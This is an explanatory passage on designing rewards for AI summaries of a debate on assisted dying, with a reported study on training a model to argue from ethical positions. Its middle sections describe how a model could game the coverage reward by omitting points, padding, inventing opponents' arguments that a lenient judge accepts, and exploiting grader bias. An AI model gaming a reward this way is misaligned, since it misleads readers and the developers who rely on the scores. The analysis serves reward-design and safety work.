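| 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The average of the two sides' coverage scores is highest when the summary keeps all three objections and only one of the four points in favour. Each objection counts for a third of its side's coverage and each supporting point for only a quarter, so a model trained on the average would learn to favour whichever side made fewer points. The lower of the two scores is highest when the summary keeps two points from each side.

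### How a model could exploit the reward

The formula has loopholes that models tend to learn to exploit in training. A copy of the whole debate would score 1, so the reward needs a word limit. Deleting F2 from Summary 2 would raise its score from 0.25 to 0.33, because the opponents' coverage would still be the lower of the two and F2's missing caveat would no longer count against the summary. Counting all six qualifications in the debate, including those attached to points the summary omits, would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise some omitted points twice.

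Invented arguments are harder to prevent. Suppose Summary 2 added that opponents "fear doctors will miss treatable depression", and a lenient judge accepted this as A3. The opponents' coverage would double from 0.33 to 0.67. Even if another check flagged the statement as unsupported, the penalty would be only 0.5 × 1/6, or 0.08. To discourage invention, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from a false match, and it applies only when the checker detects the invention. The best checkers still miss a substantial share of unsupported claims.

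A model could be rewarded for padding if the judge counts the points in the summary instead of checking a fixed list. It could state A1 in three ways and get credit for three objections. A reward for giving both sides equal space would also encourage padding whenever one side had said less. Matching each point on the list only once, as Fu and colleagues do, prevents this.

A reward based on the lower score also assumes that there are two sides worth reporting. If nobody had opposed the bill, the opponents' coverage would be undefined (0 ÷ 0), and setting it to 0 would train the model to make up opponents. On questions of fact without a source text, the same reward would encourage false balance, so developers should use it only where both sides have spoken or the dispute is about values.

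The grader may also favour one side. If it counts the supporters' points when they are mentioned briefly but the opponents' points only when they are spelled out, the trained model will learn to give the opponents more words. Its summaries will then score as balanced but seem unbalanced to readers. A second model judge may have the same bias, so it is better to have people from both sides count the points in a sample of summaries and compare their counts for each side with the grader's.

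### Rewarding good argument

None of these methods rewards steelmanning directly. The closest experiment rewards a model for arguing well from an assigned ethical position. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used logic software to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. They had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair in both orders and judged which answer was better argued. It was then trained with rewards for the answers that won these comparisons.

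The judge was reasonably accurate at the start. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with people's preferences between human-written arguments 78.5% of the time. Even so, training changed how the model wrote more than how well it judged. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Possibility words such as "may" also became more common, so the model still hedged at times.

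| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. The study covers one small model, trained once for each version, and nobody checked the trained model's arguments against human opinion. It is also unclear whether the change came from rewarding argument quality or from letting the model judge itself. Still, the words it used less after training are the ones that express concessions. A summariser trained this way might report A2 as a firm warning that eligibility will widen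 and leave out the countries where it has not widened.

The average answer also grew from 780 words to 1,078. The reward penalised length only relative to the other answers in the group, so all the answers could grow together without penalty. A fixed limit on the length of a summary would prevent that.

Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, had the same weakness. It reduced changes of verdict to 2.1% and siding with the storyteller to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of its replies, almost four times as often as after training. If a summariser behaves the same way, requests for "the case against assisted suicide" and "the case against medical aid in dying" could produce different accounts of the same speeches.
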